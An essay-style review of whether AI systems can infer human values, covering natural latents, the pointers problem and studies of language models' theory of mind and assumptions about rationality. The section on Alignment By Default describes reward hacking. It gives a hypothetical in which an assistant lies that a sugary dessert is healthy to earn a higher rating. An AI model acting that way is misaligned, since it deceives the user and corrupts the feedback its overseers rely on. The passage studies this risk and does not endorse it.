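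The evidence that different minds share concepts is mixed. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points out that babies learn new words from a few examples, so they must already have most of the relevant concepts. But babies are human, and a shared human psychology would explain this just as well. The paper also cites signs that different neural networks converge on similar internal representations, an idea known as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

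*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) casts doubt on some of those signs. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), larger models can score as more similar for purely statistical reasons. After a correction for this, larger models were still more alike in which items they placed close together, but the trend towards greater overall similarity mostly disappeared. For example, two models might both place "craving" next to "hunger" but arrange the rest of the emotions differently. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers can reach different conclusions about convergence because they use different criteria for similarity.

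*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models were more similar to each other (0.864) than trained ones were (0.612), so some of the similarity comes from their shared design rather than from anything they learned about the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similar internal structures don't prove that two models represent the same thing. These studies also compare machines with other machines, which could match each other perfectly and still differ from people.

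The case for convergence is stronger for understanding feelings than for sharing them. A system that couldn't tell when the woman was angry would fail to predict her complaint about the manager, so a good predictor of people should come to understand anger without anyone building that in. It doesn't need to feel angry on her behalf, just as a con artist can understand his victim's hopes well without caring about them. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* argues that people need no special module for empathy. Even if that is right, it is because of how mammalian brains work, and a machine need not work the same way. Copying the way people understand feelings could still be useful, because the machine might then handle unfamiliar cases more as a person would.

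### The pointers problem

A machine with excellent concepts of its own may still lack the concepts that a person's values are about. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth shows that this difficulty would remain even if people were perfectly rational, so it is separate from the problem of biases.

People mostly care about things in the world as they understand it, rather than about what they see and hear. A woman who wants her friends to be happy doesn't just want them to look happy. Suppose a machine asks her to rank possible futures by looking at pictures of them. If one future includes a massacre that the pictures don't show, she may rank it as highly as a peaceful one. If she gives low ranks to futures whose pictures include news reports of mass graves, the machine may learn only that she doesn't want massacres reported. To serve her values, it has to aim at the things she cares about rather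 than her impressions of them.

But some of those things may not exist. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. Suppose the woman wants her grandfather's ghost to be at peace, and the machine's model of the world contains no ghosts. The machine could make her believe that he is at peace, but she wants him to be at peace, not just to believe that he is. It could also ignore the wish, or look for something real that the wish might be about, such as the care of his grave. The last option seems the kindest, but the machine can't derive it from physics, and she might say that it isn't what she meant.

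The pointers problem is to find which things in the world, or in the machine's model of it, correspond to the things in a person's model. The machine will make worse predictions if it adopts the person's model, but its own model may contain nothing that her values apply to. Asking her to approve the machine's actions directly doesn't avoid the problem, because the actions may not fit her model either. For example, a premodern thinker could hardly have judged a proposal for genetic engineering.

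Wentworth and Lorell offer a partial solution by proving when one observer's concept must have a counterpart in another's. Let X₁ and X₂ be two separate sets of observations, such as the woman's evening choices in January and in February. A concept Λ (lambda) is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

- Once Λ is known, January gives no further information about February: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
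- An observer can work out Λ from either month alone.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is a standard example. A thermometer in any part of the gas can measure it, and once we know it, observing the molecules in one part gives us no more information about those in a distant part.

Suppose two observers make the same predictions, and each has concepts that fully explain how the two months are connected. If one observer's concept is a natural latent, the other can work it out from their own concepts, whatever those are. This is because anything that can be learned from either month alone must be part of what connects them, so any full explanation of the connection has to include it. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. The results still hold approximately when the conditions are only approximately met.

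Suppose everyone at the canteen is one of two types, those who take cake on 88% of evenings and those who take it on 12%. A month of meals is enough to identify the woman's type almost with certainty, and once it is known, her January meals don't help to predict her February ones. Her type is therefore very nearly a natural latent, and a machine that predicts her well must have some equivalent of it. But "she wants fruit and gives in to temptation" and "she wants cake and orders fruit for show" predict the same meals, so her meals can't show which is true. The theorem therefore guarantees that the machine has an equivalent of her habit, but not that it distinguishes between these preferences as people do, though it may happen to.

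The theorem doesn't help with the ghost either, because it assumes that both observers make the same predictions, and someone who believes in ghosts may make different predictions from someone who doesn't. Natural latents also don't always exist. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a critique from June 2026, says that this line of research still lacks a good range of worked examples.

### Predicting, extending and acting on human judgements

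People who disagree about whether a machine could understand human values may be answering different questions. One is whether it can predict human judgements, which researchers can test by describing cases to it and comparing its answers with what people say. A good score shows that the machine can reproduce human categories, but not that it uses them for anything else. For example, it could correctly predict that the woman's friends will say "she gave in" while modelling her as fully rational.

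An AI may still not apply those judgements to unfamiliar cases as people would. It fails in this way in the pessimistic scenario, and de Font-Reaulx's value generalization problem concerns the same failure. Tests designed for people may not detect it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that an exam written for humans is a valid test of a language model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the ways humans do. A student who answers twenty questions about guilt correctly probably understands guilt, because examiners choose questions that catch the usual confusions. A model may not share those confusions, so it could answer all twenty correctly and still make a mistake that no student would make.

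The commenter on *Figuring out what Alice wants* raises the related concern that a machine that considers far more actions than a person does will often reach strange cases where the person's concepts give bad answers. Armstrong replies that the machine should treat a preference as strong in typical cases and weaker in less typical ones. Someone who believes in helping a drowning person clearly wants the machine to help if a child falls into a river, even by a method she has never heard of. His approach is sensible, but the machine also has to notice when a case is no longer typical, and a person might disagree with it about which cases those are.

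A machine that did both of these well might still not act on what it had learned. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth describes how training could make it do so. If a system already has a simple internal representation of what people want, designers could train it on ratings of its behaviour. Using that representation would be an easy way to score well, so the system might come to aim at what people want. But it could score even better by modelling how people produce the ratings, including their mistakes. To prevent this, the ratings would have to be accurate enough to point towards human values but too noisy to reveal the details of the rating process, and Wentworth warns that it may be impossible to meet both conditions. In 2020 he put the chance of success at 10% to 20%, assuming the system already had the right representation.

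If the woman rates each meal the assistant orders, a system that aims to please her and a system that aims for high ratings will mostly order the same food. They differ when the kitchen runs out of fruit and the assistant could order a sugary dessert and tell her it is healthy. If she believes it, she may rate the dessert higher than an honest apology.

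## What language models show about non-human readers of people

Language models learn to predict large amounts of human text without having a human body or upbringing. Developers usually train them further on people's ratings, and nobody programs a theory of mind into them. They are therefore a good test of whether an interpreter can work out what people believe and want without ever having felt things like hunger or embarrassment.

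### Tests of mistaken beliefs

The usual test of theory of mind is the false-belief test. A boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard, and his mother moves it while he is out. The experimenter asks a child where Maxi will look for it. Very young children tend to point to where the chocolate is now. To answer correctly, a child has to keep Maxi's belief apart from her own. This ability typically develops between the ages of three and seven, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

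An experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave OpenAI's models a false-belief test that asks for probabilities. A character believes that an object is in a blue container when it is in a red one, and the model estimates how likely she is to look in each. GPT-5 gave the blue container about 100%, however much reasoning it did first. The older GPT-4o gave it about 77% when the story revealed where the object was, and only 43% when it did not.

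Psychologists had used this test to study the "curse of knowledge", a person's tendency to expect others to act on facts that only that person knows. GPT-5 showed no sign of it, which makes its answers more logical than people's but less humanlike. It may also be too certain, since a real person sometimes forgets where she left something.

A correct answer to the original test proves little, because Maxi's story and its solution are widely available online and probably in the training data. Researchers therefore write new stories, or change old ones so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. In one classic story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes the label. In a changed version, the bag is transparent, so she can see the popcorn and shouldn't believe the label.

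*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) used altered tasks of this kind and lists 14 scores for each model. Claude earned full marks on ten when it reasoned step by step and on four when it did not. GPT-5 earned full marks on eight. They all scored zero on the same two. In one confused answer, a model wrote that a written label can influence a person's belief even when it contradicts what she has just done. The model seems to have applied the lesson of the original story where it doesn't hold.

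The models' reasoning sometimes described the task as a classic false-belief test. This could mean that they recognise the puzzle and recall its solution. According to the paper, this is probably not the whole explanation, because reasoning also improved their answers on other types of task.

Results from before 2025 now matter mainly as history. In 2023, Tomer Ullman showed that GPT-3.5 often passed a false-belief test and then failed a trivially changed version, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. A broader comparison in 2024 found that GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and did better than them on irony and other non-literal remarks. On ToMBench, which has eight kinds of task in English and Chinese, GPT-4 scored about 10% below people.

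Michal Kosinski's early results show how much a model's rating depends on the test. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports that he found GPT-3.5 to be at the level of a nine-year-old, while *Understanding Large Language Models* reports that he found GPT-4, a stronger model, to be at the level of a six-year-old. The two summaries probably describe different versions of his study. The six-year-old rating comes from 40 new stories. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote them for the study, so the models could not have memorised them.

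These tests have a limitation for value learning, however well models score on them. The story includes where Maxi left his chocolate, so there is a right answer about what he believes. But a story in which a woman orders fruit and takes cake doesn't establish what she wants.

### Models that expect people to be rational

An assistant also needs to know how people go wrong. Suppose someone can have £50 for certain or a 50% chance of £110. The gamble is worth £55 on average, so a person who maximises expected value takes it, but many people prefer the certain £50. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, tested whether language models account for this when predicting people's choices. They asked five models from 2024 what a participant would choose in 9,831 problems of this kind, each answered by at least 15 people.

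They compared the answers using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of answers always rise and fall together and 0 when they are unrelated. People's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the choices that maximise expected value. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of those people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the same standard, as if participants would calculate the expected values and choose accordingly.

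Without step-by-step reasoning, the models predicted less rational choices, but most models' predictions were also less accurate. GPT-4 Turbo seemed to ignore the probabilities completely in some problems. In a side experiment, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose. These predictions were less rational than its predictions about people, and closer to what the human participants had chosen.

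The answer format explains part of the gap. With reasoning switched on, the researchers collected a single prediction of A or B for each problem, which can't match a group that splits 60 to 40. But the pattern was much the same when they asked what proportion of people would choose each option.

The second experiment went in the other direction, from choices to preferences. It reused a 2017 study in which participants saw 47 choices that one person had made between bundles of sweets. Every chosen bundle contained a sweet called X. Knowing nothing else about the person, participants ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked X.

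The rational way to do this is to add up the values of the sweets in each bundle, assume the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, and apply Bayes' rule. Suppose each sweet is worth either one or three points to him, with even odds. If he chooses X over A, the probability that X is worth three points rises from 50% to 69%. If he chooses X over A and B together, it rises to 78%. A second version replaced the sweets with electric shocks. Suppose each shock is worth either minus one or minus three points to him, again with even odds. If he accepts shock X to avoid A, the probability that X is the milder kind is again 69%. If he accepts X to avoid A and B together, it is only 57%, because most people would take one shock over two whatever they thought of X.

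With sweets, people's rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with this kind of calculation. So although people often choose irrationally, they interpreted someone else's choices as if that person were rational. The models did the same, and the stronger ones did it better.

| Model, reasoning step by step | Predicted choices compared with people's real choices | Predicted choices compared with the highest expected value | Inferred preferences compared with people's inferences (sweets) |
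|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

GPT-4o came closer than the 70-billion-parameter Llama to the rational standard and to human interpretations, but hardly any closer to what people do. When the choices involved shocks, people followed the rational calculation less closely, and GPT-4o's inferences matched theirs (0.87) better than the calculation's (0.74). GPT-4o seems to have learned some of the ways people interpret one another, as well as the mathematics.

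Liu and colleagues suggest one reason is that editing removes mistakes and bad reasoning from blog posts, articles and books, so a system that learns from them may get a flattering picture of people. Writers also often explain people's actions, usually by giving reasons for them. A model could learn from such text how people explain each other's behaviour without learning how they behave.

This error matters for value learning because a learner that expects too much rationality will treat mistakes as preferences. When the woman in the canteen takes the cake, it will tend to conclude that she wanted cake. The experiment with sweets doesn't show that models would do this, since it gave neither people nor models any sign of temptation. People readily inferred a lapse in the doughnut shop experiments when a walker's route suggested one.

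Liu and colleagues also did not ask people to predict others' choices between the gambles. They cite a 2006 study in which people underestimated how far others were from neutral about risk. People may therefore make the same mistake as the models, though perhaps a smaller one.

### Whether newer models do the same

Later studies mostly measure what models choose for themselves, which is a different question. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave three pairs of gambles, in many variations, to 20 models and 360 Americans. The choices of models trained to reason, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations between 0.86 and 1 with those of someone who maximises expected payoff. That correlation was 0.14 for the people, partly because the researchers had picked gambles on which people are known to depart from the rational answer. No leading model's choices had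 a correlation above 0.42 with the people's choices.

Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) likewise found that models which reason before answering maximise expected gains unless instructed otherwise. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found that models standing in for participants in business experiments reproduced the direction of many human biases but were, on average, more rational than people.

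A model could choose like an economist and still predict that other people won't. A guessing game tests this more directly, because winning depends on predicting the other players. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. If the others pick at random, the average is about 50 and the best guess is 33. If they all guess 33, the best guess is 22, and rational players who expect each other to be rational end up at 0. Real players stop much earlier. In one experiment with groups of 18, first-year students picked 29 on average.

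HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* describes a study that put models into 16 versions of this game. The models chose numbers near 0 against game theorists and higher ones against students, but often still went too low because they overestimated how much people reason. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* reports that the models included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the result extends beyond the models that Liu and colleagues tested.

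*Strategizing with AI* by Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that the prompt told each model it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. A low number might therefore mean that the model overestimated the students, or only that it played the role of a student badly. The models were also imperfect strategists, since none used the fact that 0 can never lose in a two-player game, where the lower number always wins.

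However, *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) found that models playing rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma departed from the theoretical solution in the same directions as people, but further. They cooperated more when the prompt suggested that the game might continue, even when the stated chance of another round was zero. This suggests that models are not always more rational than people. Still, a model's own choices seem to be a poor guide to a person's, and its predictions of people's errors need checking.

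The choices can even match for the wrong reasons. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked 12 models to choose between cheaper and better versions of everyday products, such as jam. The theory they tested says that a person compares jars by

value = a × quality − b × price,

and that the setting changes the weights. In a farm shop, jam seems like a treat, so a goes up relative to b. In a convenience store, it is just something for the cupboard. The models' choices shifted as the theory predicts, and on average they were more than twice as likely to pick the better product when the prompt suggested a treat.

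Sun and colleagues then varied the prices and qualities to estimate how much weight ten of the models gave to each. The suggestion of a treat made a model both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality in only 26% of the combinations of model and setting. The study compared the models with a theory of human choice, not with people who answered the same questions, so some of the mismatch could come from errors in the theory. But if the mismatch is real, an assistant that used its own reactions to predict a shopper's choices would do well only until prices changed.

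### Seeing the same things as similar

A learner can also go wrong by grouping things differently from how people do. Suppose a household robot steals a sweet and its owner scolds it. A person would expect the robot to conclude that other kinds of theft are bad too. A robot that grouped actions by the objects involved might conclude only that it should leave sweets alone.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, studied this effect. In their simplest theoretical case, a learner knows a person's scores for two actions, y₁ and y₂, measured from a neutral point of 0, and estimates her score for a third as

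c × (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + d).

Here c is how similar the learner rates the new action to each of the other two, and d is how similar those two are. Suppose she gives −30 to stealing sweets and −20 to stealing a coin, and d is 0.5. If the learner rates refusing to pay a taxi driver as very similar to both (c = 0.8), it predicts a score of about −27. If it rates the similarity as low (c = 0.1), it predicts about −3 and might refuse to pay.

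The main experiment used 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper" and "Pay for a nice cup of coffee at the local cafe". Twenty people scored every action from 0 to 100 on ten aspects of value: morality, compassion, fairness, honesty, integrity, loyalty, enjoyability, difficulty, and the effects on social status and popularity. Another 200 people judged how similar pairs of actions were.

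The learner faced a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. In each of 1,000 rounds, it chose one of ten available actions and received roughly that action's average human score as its reward. These rounds included only 25 of the 50 actions. The researchers then tested the learner on the other 25 without further feedback. Any choice with a score below 50 counted as bad.

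Each learner took its similarity judgements from one of 20 language models, and these judgements stayed fixed. Wynn and colleagues could therefore test whether learners did better when their model's judgements were closer to people's. Agreement with people was modest, ranging from 0.06 for the worst model to 0.40 for GPT-4, but learners with more human-like judgements still generally scored better on unseen actions. The correlation between agreement and score was 0.63 for morality, between 0.23 and 0.61 for eight other aspects, and −0.24 for difficulty.

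In a control experiment, the learner made about 38 immoral choices in 1,000 rounds while learning morality when it used people's own similarity judgements. It made 594 when it instead judged actions similar if their descriptions had the same length.

The result about safety during learning is weaker. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, learners with more human-like judgements made slightly more bad choices in the first phase. Wynn and colleagues explain that most of these choices scored just under the cut-off of 50, and that the same learners made far fewer seriously bad choices. That is reassuring, but it also means the result depends on where the researchers set the cut-off.

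Nine chat models also played the game directly in text. Most averaged less than one immoral choice each, which left little variation to explain, and the correlation between human-like similarity and reward fell to 0.1. These models had already been trained extensively on human preferences. Human-like similarity may still matter for them in harder cases, which this game could not test.

### From people in general to one person

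The learner in this experiment was meant to represent an assistant getting to know its user, but the scores it learned were averages over 20 Americans. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty was the exception because people differ in what they find hard, so no shared representation of the actions helps. After difficulty, human-like similarity helped least with enjoyability, where the correlation was 0.23, and people's tastes also vary a good deal. The food preferences of the woman in the canteen are probably more like enjoyability than like fairness.

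The experiment with sweets did concern one person's preferences, which could be inferred from as little as a single choice because the choice had a simple structure and the person had no history. In ordinary life, the useful clues are often personal. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. An observer who knows that Ben hates anchovies will suspect a mistake. A language model could draw the same conclusion if someone told it about Ben, but with only general knowledge of shoppers, it would order more anchovies.

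Good results for an average person also don't guarantee good results for everyone. Ge and colleagues recruited their participants in the United States, and Wynn and colleagues surveyed only English speakers there. People read faces and voices from their own culture better than those from others, and non-autistic people often misread autistic people. A model that learns from text could inherit both problems, because it learns most about the people who write most, and often learns about everyone else from what those people say. If the woman came from a family that considers refusing cake an insult to whoever baked it, a model might still interpret her eating a slice as a failure of willpower.

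An assistant could reduce this risk by asking her. It could also keep considering several explanations and give her later choices more weight than its first impression, although choices alone won't show whether she acted on a preference or had a lapse.

### Whether theory of mind has to be built in

Armstrong expected that designers would have to deliberately give an AI a human theory of mind, because people use theirs without being able to say how it works. Language models are evidence against much of this. They answer most questions about mistaken beliefs correctly, and GPT-4o ranked 47 choices almost exactly as people do, although nobody programmed rules for either task. For everyday cases, the evidence fits his optimistic scenario better than his pessimistic one.

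But the models learned this from human text, not from watching the world as an alien might. Novels, advice columns and court reports are full of people interpreting one another, and on a deflationary reading, the models simply reproduce those interpretations. If so, shared psychology enters through the training data, and the models' success is no evidence of what an interpreter could manage without it. The results from Liu and colleagues fit this reading well, because the models resembled people's explanations of behaviour more than the behaviour itself.

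One reply is that borrowing can involve more than looking up answers. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports an internal mechanism in language models that separates what a character believes from what is true, and finds that the models reuse part of it for beliefs about other people's beliefs. Memorised answers wouldn't require such a general mechanism. The paper also cites a study of 41 open models in which larger models were more sensitive to what a character could know. That study found that patterns in language could not fully explain people's sensitivity to this, so people may be using something that text does not supply.

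It is also unclear why a designer should care where the ability comes from. Children, too, learn much of what they understand about other people from talk and stories. Armstrong wanted to extract the assumptions that people make about one another, and training on text may be the easiest way found so far to do that. On this view, the deflationary reading is largely correct, and it supports the shared-psychology assumption because the models depend on human judgements being informative.

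How a language model learned to interpret people matters when an assistant weighs its evidence. If the model learned from writers who think like the woman's friends, its agreement with them adds little, just as another like-minded friend's would. Her choices on a private form, or her pleasure while she eats, would be better evidence because they come from her rather than from another reader of the same kind.
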